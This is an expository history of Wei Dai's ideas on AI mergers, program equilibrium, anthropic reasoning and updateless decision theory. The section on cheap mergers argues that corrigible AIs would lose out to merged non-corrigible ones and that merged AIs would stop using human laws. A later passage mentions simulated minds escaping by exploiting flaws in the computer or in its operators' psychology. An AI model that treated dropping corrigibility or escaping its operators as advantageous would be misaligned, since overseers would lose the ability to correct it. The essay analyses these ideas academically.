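Dai returned to the paperclip example years later, in a debate about "geometric rationality", a proposal that drops the standard axioms for this kind of reason. One way to apply it to a group is to multiply the members' expected utilities instead of adding them. If the merged AI pursues paperclips with probability *q*, the product is 0.99*q* × 0.98(1 − *q*). This is zero if the AI always picks the same goal, and highest when *q* is one half. A merged AI that maximised the product would therefore choose to toss a fair coin.

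Critics replied that such a rule is a method of bargaining, not a theory of rational preference. They cited the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in the 1950s that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if the preferences of the group and its members all obey the standard axioms and the group respects what its members unanimously want. His result assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so it applies to the paperclip example but not to the safe.

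The coin toss does not help with the safe. Using it to choose between the two utility functions would change nothing, because the AIs disagree about the combination, not about the value of the contents. They could toss for whose prior the new AI should have, but each would then expect only a 50% chance that the new AI would use the right guess. Even if the new AI never spent the loser's dollar, each original would expect 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.35 utils. They would still refuse to merge, because each expects 2.7 utils from staying separate.

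Another suggestion from the geometric rationality debate, made by a critic, works better here. It gives a combined agent a utility function that depends on facts about the world. If the two AIs are A and B, and the new AI keeps the averaged prior, it could count A's interests double if A's combination is right, not at all if B's is, and normally if neither is. It would treat B the same way. The new AI would then calculate that trying A's combination with A's dollar is worth 0.45 × 2 × 3 = 2.7 utils, while the dollar's other use is still worth 2 on average. It therefore tries both combinations, as A and B would have done.

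An AI like this maximises expected utility, so the safe example does not prove that merged AIs must be irrational either. It is a strange design, though, because the new AI stops caring about A altogether if B's combination opens the safe. Both original AIs would accept these terms because the merger is in effect a bet on whose prior is right, and each is confident of winning. Dai's examples are therefore a stronger objection to the recipe in "trade or merge?", which blends the priors and the utility functions separately, than to expected utility itself.

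### Programs that read one another

Game theorists had found another way to achieve cooperation before Dai's threads. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts, and no player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they match, and defects if they don't. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. However, the program also defects against a copy of itself that has one extra blank line.

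Dai connected this research with mergers in July 2009. He pointed out that Freeman's method for proving source code becomes a method for merging with one change: after A and B have watched the new machine being built, B also shuts down and hands over its property. Dai called the technique "secure joint construction" and conjectured that it allows exactly the same cooperation as knowing each other's source code. In one model of it, a service builds a machine to run whatever program the players send in. If they all send the same program and transfer their resources to the machine, it cooperates on behalf of them all. If any player holds back, it defects.

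An AI might still hesitate to transfer its property first. The AIs can program the new machine to act exactly as A would if B fails to transfer, and exactly as B would if A fails to, so that neither loses anything by going first.

One critic doubted that merging added anything, since two AIs able to arrange all this might already count as a single process running in two places. Dai replied with the example of two people who build a robot, give it everything they own, and die. He saw no use in saying that they had been a single process all along. The critic also thought it pointless to study agreements without saying how the AIs would reach them. This objection is stronger, because an AI that could prove its code first might rewrite itself to accept only a very unfair deal and then prove that it had done so. The other AI would have to take the deal or get nothing, unless it was the kind of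 agent that refuses to give in to such tactics.

By then Dai was reading about bargaining. Timelines Wiki lists an introduction to cooperative game theory that he posted on LessWrong exactly a year after "trade or merge?". Cooperative game theory is the study of how players who can make binding agreements share the gains. Dai later said his preliminary ideas on SL4 had been an attempt to reinvent parts of it.

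Meanwhile, others were looking for programs that could cooperate without being identical. The LessWrong post *AI cooperation in practice* drew Dai into a discussion of programs that search for proofs about each other. Researchers published a general theory of such programs in 2014. A simple example is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two of these programs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

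If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate. This works even if their source code is quite different. If the proof system is sound, neither program will ever cooperate with an opponent that defects.

The 2014 theory lets programs search for proofs with unlimited time and memory. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources, which makes the result relevant to programs that could actually run. Later theorems on "open-source" agents, whose code is visible to the other players, do not depend on the programming language.

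As of 2026, research on program equilibrium still assumes that players can read each other's real code. It therefore shows what AIs could do if Dai's first question of July 2008 were answered, but it does not answer it. The theory does make the coin toss easier to arrange, because programs that know each other's code can generate random numbers jointly, using cryptography to stop either side from rigging the result.

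### What cheap mergers would mean for people

More than a decade after the SL4 threads, Dai used the idea of merging to criticise two hopes about the future of AI. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) first considered an argument by Robin Hanson, who had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retired people don't need their neighbours to share their values, only to obey laws that protect property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

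Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the same laws they used with humans. Working to preserve today's legal institutions would then probably be futile, provided that nearly all the powerful AIs merge. If checking a merger still takes a lot of resources, or AIs can't agree on terms, they may still need contracts and courts, and Hanson's argument keeps some of its force.

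The second hope was that an AI could be both safe and competitive. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that a human can shut them down or change how they work. It seemed to Dai that a corrigible AI could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way. If its potential partners insisted on a merged AI that no human could switch off, it would have to refuse. It would then permanently face the inefficiencies of trading, while its rivals avoided them by merging.

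Dai returned to the comparison with companies in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). The cost of coordinating human employees rises faster than their number, which limits how large a company can usefully grow. Dai argued that AI with general, human-like ability would remove much of this cost, so far larger organisations could be efficient.

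## How did Dai's ideas about many universes lead to updateless decision theory?

The 2008 merger examples challenged standard decision theory on the question of what a group of AIs should maximise. By then Dai had spent nearly ten years working on another problem with the theory, mostly on the everything-list. If every possible universe exists, many of them contain people with exactly the same thoughts and memories as the person making a decision. That person can't tell which of them he or she is, and standard decision theory has no rule for dealing with this uncertainty.

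### Which observer am I?

One response is the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if picked at random from all observers of a given class. If a hundred people wake up in identical rooms, and ninety of the doors are blue on the outside, each person should be 90% sure that their door is blue.

The rule is hard to apply in a multiverse because nobody knows which class to use, and the class may be infinite. Dai told Bostrom in April 1999 that nobody can be equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers. Probabilities have to add up to one, but these would add up to infinity if each observer had the same positive chance, and to zero if each had none.

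Unequal weights avoid this. UDASSA, which Dai seems to have proposed in January 1999, bases the weight of a moment of experience on the length of a program that picks it out. Such a program might first generate a universe and then give a location in it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a moment that takes ten more bits to pick out counts about a thousandth as much. The name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-sampling assumption".

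In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007), Dai accepted that the scheme might, oddly, give people a reason to want a unique, easily found arrow pointing at them, since the arrow would shorten the program. He added that they needn't spend anything on building one.

In June 1999 Dai still thought people needed a sampling rule even to learn from a computer screen. His example was reading "3.14159" in the output of a mathematics program. To work out how strongly this supports the claim that the fifth decimal digit of pi is 9, a person must know how likely he or she would be to read those digits if they were wrong. Knowing that somebody would read them isn't enough, because in a big enough multiverse somebody reads every possible output.

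### Choosing for every copy at once

Dai dropped the question in February 2001. That month he imagined a question-answering oracle that has no consciousness, so most versions of the self-sampling assumption would not count it as an observer, but it can still make good decisions. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen across all the worlds if every instance gave that answer, and then it gives the best one.

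Dai argued that people could do the same. Suppose someone can pay $1 for a ticket that returns $3 if a coin they can't see has landed heads. If all their copies buy the ticket, those in heads worlds gain $2 and those in tails worlds lose $1. Someone who cares equally about both sets of worlds should buy, without needing to ask which set they are in.

Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that the buyer still has to know how much weight each set of worlds has. He also warned that sufficiently good simulations would be conscious, so consulting the oracle could create "a peculiar multiverse" when its owner only wanted to know how many cans of vegetables to buy. Dai replied that an agent may care about any feature of the whole structure of computation, and that the oracle's designers could tell it to ignore minds inside its own calculations. He also thought that anthropic reasoning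 could not exist apart from a decision theory, because nothing stops people from believing whatever they like if the belief has no effect on what anybody does.

This reply did not refute Mallah's first point, and Hal Finney developed it that December. In *relevance of the real measure* (2001), Finney imagined somebody who cares only about what happens if an unlikely outcome occurs, and bets everything on that outcome. Such a person is rational "in a certain sense", but will probably experience the likely outcome and regret the bet. He concluded that people can't set the weights to suit themselves.

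In June 2002 Dai made another argument against the self-sampling assumption, which lasted thirteen days. Dai described a game for four copies of one person. Two of them see the millionth binary digit of pi, and two see the opposite digit. None knows which pair he is in, and all four must guess the true digit. In the simpler of the game's two versions, the prizes go to the original person. The first pair wins a TV and a stereo if everyone guesses the digit he sees, and the second pair wins two TVs if everyone guesses the other digit.

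Suppose a first TV is worth 10 to the original, a stereo 8, and a second TV only 2. A TV and a stereo are then worth 18 together, and two TVs 12. But a copy who thinks he is equally likely to be any of the four, and counts only the prize he wins himself, will guess the digit he doesn't see. That gives him a half chance of a TV, worth 5, while guessing the digit he sees gives him a quarter chance of a TV and a quarter chance of a stereo, worth 4.5. He therefore helps to win the original a second TV worth 2 instead of a stereo worth 8.

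Dai also applied the argument to pleasant experiences, which he thought a person might want to vary between copies. Finney doubted this. He wrote that the twentieth apple is worth less than the first to someone who has just eaten nineteen, but twenty people in separate universes can each enjoy one. On 27 June Dai withdrew his claim that the self-sampling assumption was incorrect and said he had probably been using it incorrectly. The prize game supports the retraction, because a copy can believe that he is equally likely to be any of the four and still choose correctly, as long as he counts the copies' combined winnings.

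### A step sideways

Dai sent the everything-list a framework for multiverse decision theory in August 2002. An agent assigns probabilities to many complete descriptions of the multiverse, some of which may be logically inconsistent. For each description, it assigns probabilities to the moments of experience it might be in. It then tests a strategy by checking whether it could do better by departing from the strategy at one of those moments while following it at all the others.

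This test is a step back from the oracle, which assumed that all its instances would give the same answer. Suppose two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma from the merger discussions, and each cares only about its own score. The oracle's reasoning leads them to cooperate, because each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Cooperation fails the 2002 test, because a copy that switched to defecting while the other cooperated would get 5.

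The framework's one lasting idea was Dai's observation that doubling the probability of being at some moment and halving the utility of what happens there leaves every decision unchanged. So nobody could settle the right probabilities without also settling what the agent values.

### Giving up UDASSA

By September 2007 Dai had rejected both halves of UDASSA. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) imagined that a mad scientist has uploaded him into a computer and will support his family if he wins a game. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die, and Dai must guess whether it shows 0. If it does, the scientist makes ninety more copies of him before he answers. The copies are identical, so they all give the same answer.

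Of every ten equally likely universes, one contains 91 copies and nine contain one each. A randomly chosen copy therefore has a 91% chance of being in the universe where the die landed on 0. Dai would still guess that the die didn't land on 0, because that answer supports his family in nine universes rather than one.

Finney agreed with Dai about how to bet but didn't think the bet showed that the 91% was wrong. He thought that if the 91 copies lived separate lives for a few days, each would have a compelling reason to believe he was in the larger group, but should still bet the other way for his family's sake. Dai answered that people have no need to calculate the 91% if they end up ignoring it.

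Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that a selfish prize would change the answer. If every copy who guessed correctly got a treat, guessing 0 would produce 91 treats across the ten universes, and guessing otherwise would produce nine. Dai's method can handle both games, because it can count treats instead of supported families, while the 91% alone gives the right choice in only one. The later *anthropic decision theory tech report* also concludes that the usual rules for anthropic probabilities are not enough to determine decisions.

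The example is a weaker objection to UDASSA as a whole because, as a commenter on Dai's later repost of the argument noticed, a program needs extra bits to specify one copy out of many. Picking out one of 91 copies takes about six and a half bits, which divides that copy's weight by 91. All the copies together then have about as much weight as a single copy would have had alone, and the probability of a 0 stays near 10%.

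Dai also objected to the weights themselves. The length of the shortest program depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it, and Dai (2007) wrote in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* that he could not even imagine what would make one of the infinitely many such machines the right one. The scheme also gives no weight to universes that no program can generate, although computation is a small part of mathematics. He had tried measuring descriptions in set theory instead, but then had to decide which set theory to use.

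Dai had been worrying about uncomputable universes for some time. In July 2005 he asked the everything-list whether anyone could formalise induction. Goertzel replied that the apparent paradoxes never arise in the experience of a finite system, but this did not reassure Dai. In 2007 he feared that somebody would program UDASSA into an AI and give it the same permanent blind spot as the Solomonoff reasoner he described on SL4 that November. He was still discussing the point in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009), three months before he published UDT.

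His solution was to stop looking for objective weights. If nobody is sampling observers, the weight of a universe can express how much an agent cares about what happens there. This answers Finney's objection from 2001, but it has the drawback that somebody who cares only about unlikely outcomes now has unusual values instead of making a mistake.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

The SL4 threads overlap most with this work on a different subject, mathematical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic has already settled but nobody has worked out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A perfect reasoner who is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those that give the digits of pi.

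Dai had raised the problem on the Extropians list in March 1999, describing a universe of twenty people. Ten of them have the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and the other ten all have the same number, a digit of pi too far along for anyone to compute. Each person knows only their own number and has to guess the digit. Somebody with a 7 should guess 7. If the digit is 7, eleven people have a 7, and otherwise only one does, so the probability that it is 7 rises from 10% to 55%.

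Yudkowsky agreed with the guess, and Bostrom, replying to Dai, derived it from the self-sampling assumption. Dai also wanted general principles. Most people seemed to think that probability theory covered such cases. Dai did not really disagree, but wanted an argument that relying on it would not lead to "subtle paradoxes". In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) told the everything-list about a paper by the economist Barton Lipman on agents who don't know all the consequences of what they know. The August 2002 framework also included such agents.

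Dai raised the subject on SL4 in a post titled "uncertainty in mathematics" on 24 August 2005. In a reply to Dai, probably in that thread, Yudkowsky agreed that people do not usually treat mathematical reasoning as part of probability theory. He mentioned work on "impossible possible worlds", which lets an agent assign some probability to situations that contain a hidden contradiction, and said he was trying to work out how to fit this into decision theory.

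In *mathematical reasoning*, Dai (2005) wrote that this work had produced some formalism but no insight into why people believe some unproved conjectures and not others. He also criticised two designs for general AI, Marcus Hutter's AIXI-tl and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which start with a handwritten policy and change it only when they can prove that the change is an improvement. If the first policy relied on a cipher that nobody had proved secure, the AI would have to keep using the cipher even after finding strong but inconclusive evidence that it was weak, because the AI could not prove that switching would help.

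This mattered in practice to cryptographers like Dai, who had to rely on informal judgement because no one had proved that any practical cipher was hard to break. Dai doubted that even a powerful AI could settle all the conjectures it needed. He cited Gregory Chaitin's argument that the usual axioms may leave many natural questions undecided, and that mathematicians should work more like physicists. Dai thought they already did, but nobody knew how to make an AI work that way.

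The other three SL4 threads are harder to connect with UDT because Timelines Wiki doesn't summarize them. They are "escape from simulation" and "dream qualia", both from 2004, and "how to do something with really small probability?" from 2007. In a much later essay, Dai suggested that simulated people might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, but we can't tell from this what he thought in 2004.

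### The theory of August 2009

Dai published the theory on 13 August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he presented as a synthesis of ideas from LessWrong and a few of his own. In the theory, an AI knows its own source code, S, and has to choose an output, Y, given an input, X, which contains all its memories and observations. Dai treated a universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI cares about a list of such programs and has a utility function over the ways they might all run.

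For each possible output *Y*, the AI considers what would follow if S returned *Y* whenever it received X. This output affects every program that runs S on X, and any program that runs different code with the same results. An AI can't work out all these consequences, so Dai gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates their probabilities. The AI chooses the *Y* with the highest value of Σ *P<sub>Y</sub>*(*E*) × *U*(*E*), where *E* is one way all the programs might run, *P<sub>Y</sub>*(*E*) is its probability if the output is *Y*, and *U*(*E*) is its utility.

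The AI never updates the weights it gives to the programs. It can still learn in the ordinary sense, as Dai showed with an urn of five red and five white balls. If the first ball drawn is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so a Bayesian gives the next one a 4/9 chance of being red. Dai's AI looks for the prediction that scores best over all possible orders of draws. Its prediction after seeing a red ball doesn't affect its score in orders that begin with a white one, so it can ignore those orders and also arrives at 4/9.

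The two methods give different answers in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posed on LessWrong earlier that year. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. An agent that updates on this sees only a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses.

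UDT compares the policies using the prior probabilities of heads and tails. An agent that pays on tails expects half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, while one that refuses expects $0. A UDT agent therefore pays, even though it knows the coin has landed tails. (Dai's version swapped heads and tails and gave the AI $100 to start with, so its expected balance is $5,050 if it pays and $100 if it doesn't.) If Omega is imperfect but equally accurate about both kinds of agent, paying is the better policy whenever Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

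An AI that could rewrite itself before the coin toss would choose to become one that hands over the $100, even though paying for nothing looks foolish to many people. Anyone designing an AI to make money from such offers would also build one that pays. UDT pays without the advance commitment that an updating agent would need.

### Where the parts came from

Dai posted "List of Problems That Motivated UDT" on LessWrong in June 2012, but the order in which the ideas appeared is easier to see from the dated messages.

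| Part of UDT | Earliest post found | On SL4 before UDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for mathematical uncertainty | Extropians, March 1999 | Yes, August 2005 |
| Choosing as if for all one's instances | everything-list, February 2001 | Not found |
| Deciding without asking which observer one is | everything-list, February 2001 | Not found |
| Preferences about the whole multiverse | everything-list, February 2001 | Not found |
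| Weights as a measure of how much one cares | everything-list, September 2007 | Not found |
| Allowing for uncomputable universes | everything-list, July 2005 | Yes, November 2007 |
| Counting programs that merely match one's own | LessWrong, August 2009 | Not found |
| Refusing to update, as an explicit rule | LessWrong, August 2009 | Not found |

The 2001 oracle comes very close to UDT. If Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the oracle, that copy is one of the instances whose answers the oracle considers. The oracle therefore sees that paying earns $10,000 in the heads worlds, and it pays. The oracle fails only if Omega predicts its answer in some other way, such as by proving a theorem about its code, because the heads worlds then contain no instance for it to find. UDT handles this case because it tracks logical consequences as well as copies.

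SL4 contributed less. Dai explained there why mathematical uncertainty mattered for building an AI, and in his 2009 theory he called that uncertainty an open problem and left it to the intuition subroutine. The 2008 threads also discussed AIs reasoning about source code, but those AIs were reasoning about each other's code to make agreements.

### Dai's own objections

Dai found a bug in the first version of UDT within six months. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ. The first version of UDT picks the best output for the input it has received, so copy 1 has to guess what copy 2 will do. Both may well reason the same way, choose A, and get nothing. In February 2010 Dai proposed UDT1.1, which chooses a complete plan for all inputs at once, such as "A if I am 1, B if I am 2".

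A harder problem concerns how long an agent thinks. In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai described two UDT agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, one of which has vastly more computing time. The agent with more time is likely to simulate the other by accident while working out the consequences of its own choice, and so learn what the other will do. It then has no reason to cooperate, so its extra computing time can prevent a deal that would have benefited both.

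Dai found a similar failure in a version of Newcomb's problem. In the standard problem, Omega fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. In this version, Omega simulates the agent for a limited time and fills the box only if the simulation decides to take it alone before the time runs out. The real agent has far longer to decide, and an agent using UDT seems to keep thinking past Omega's limit, so it finds the box empty.

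In January 2011 Dai suggested UDT2, in which an agent chooses which program to become and how long to think first. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma could then become the same cooperative program before the faster one worked out how to exploit the other. Dai never fully specified the theory, and when he reposted the proposal years later he wrote that he was "not very happy with it".
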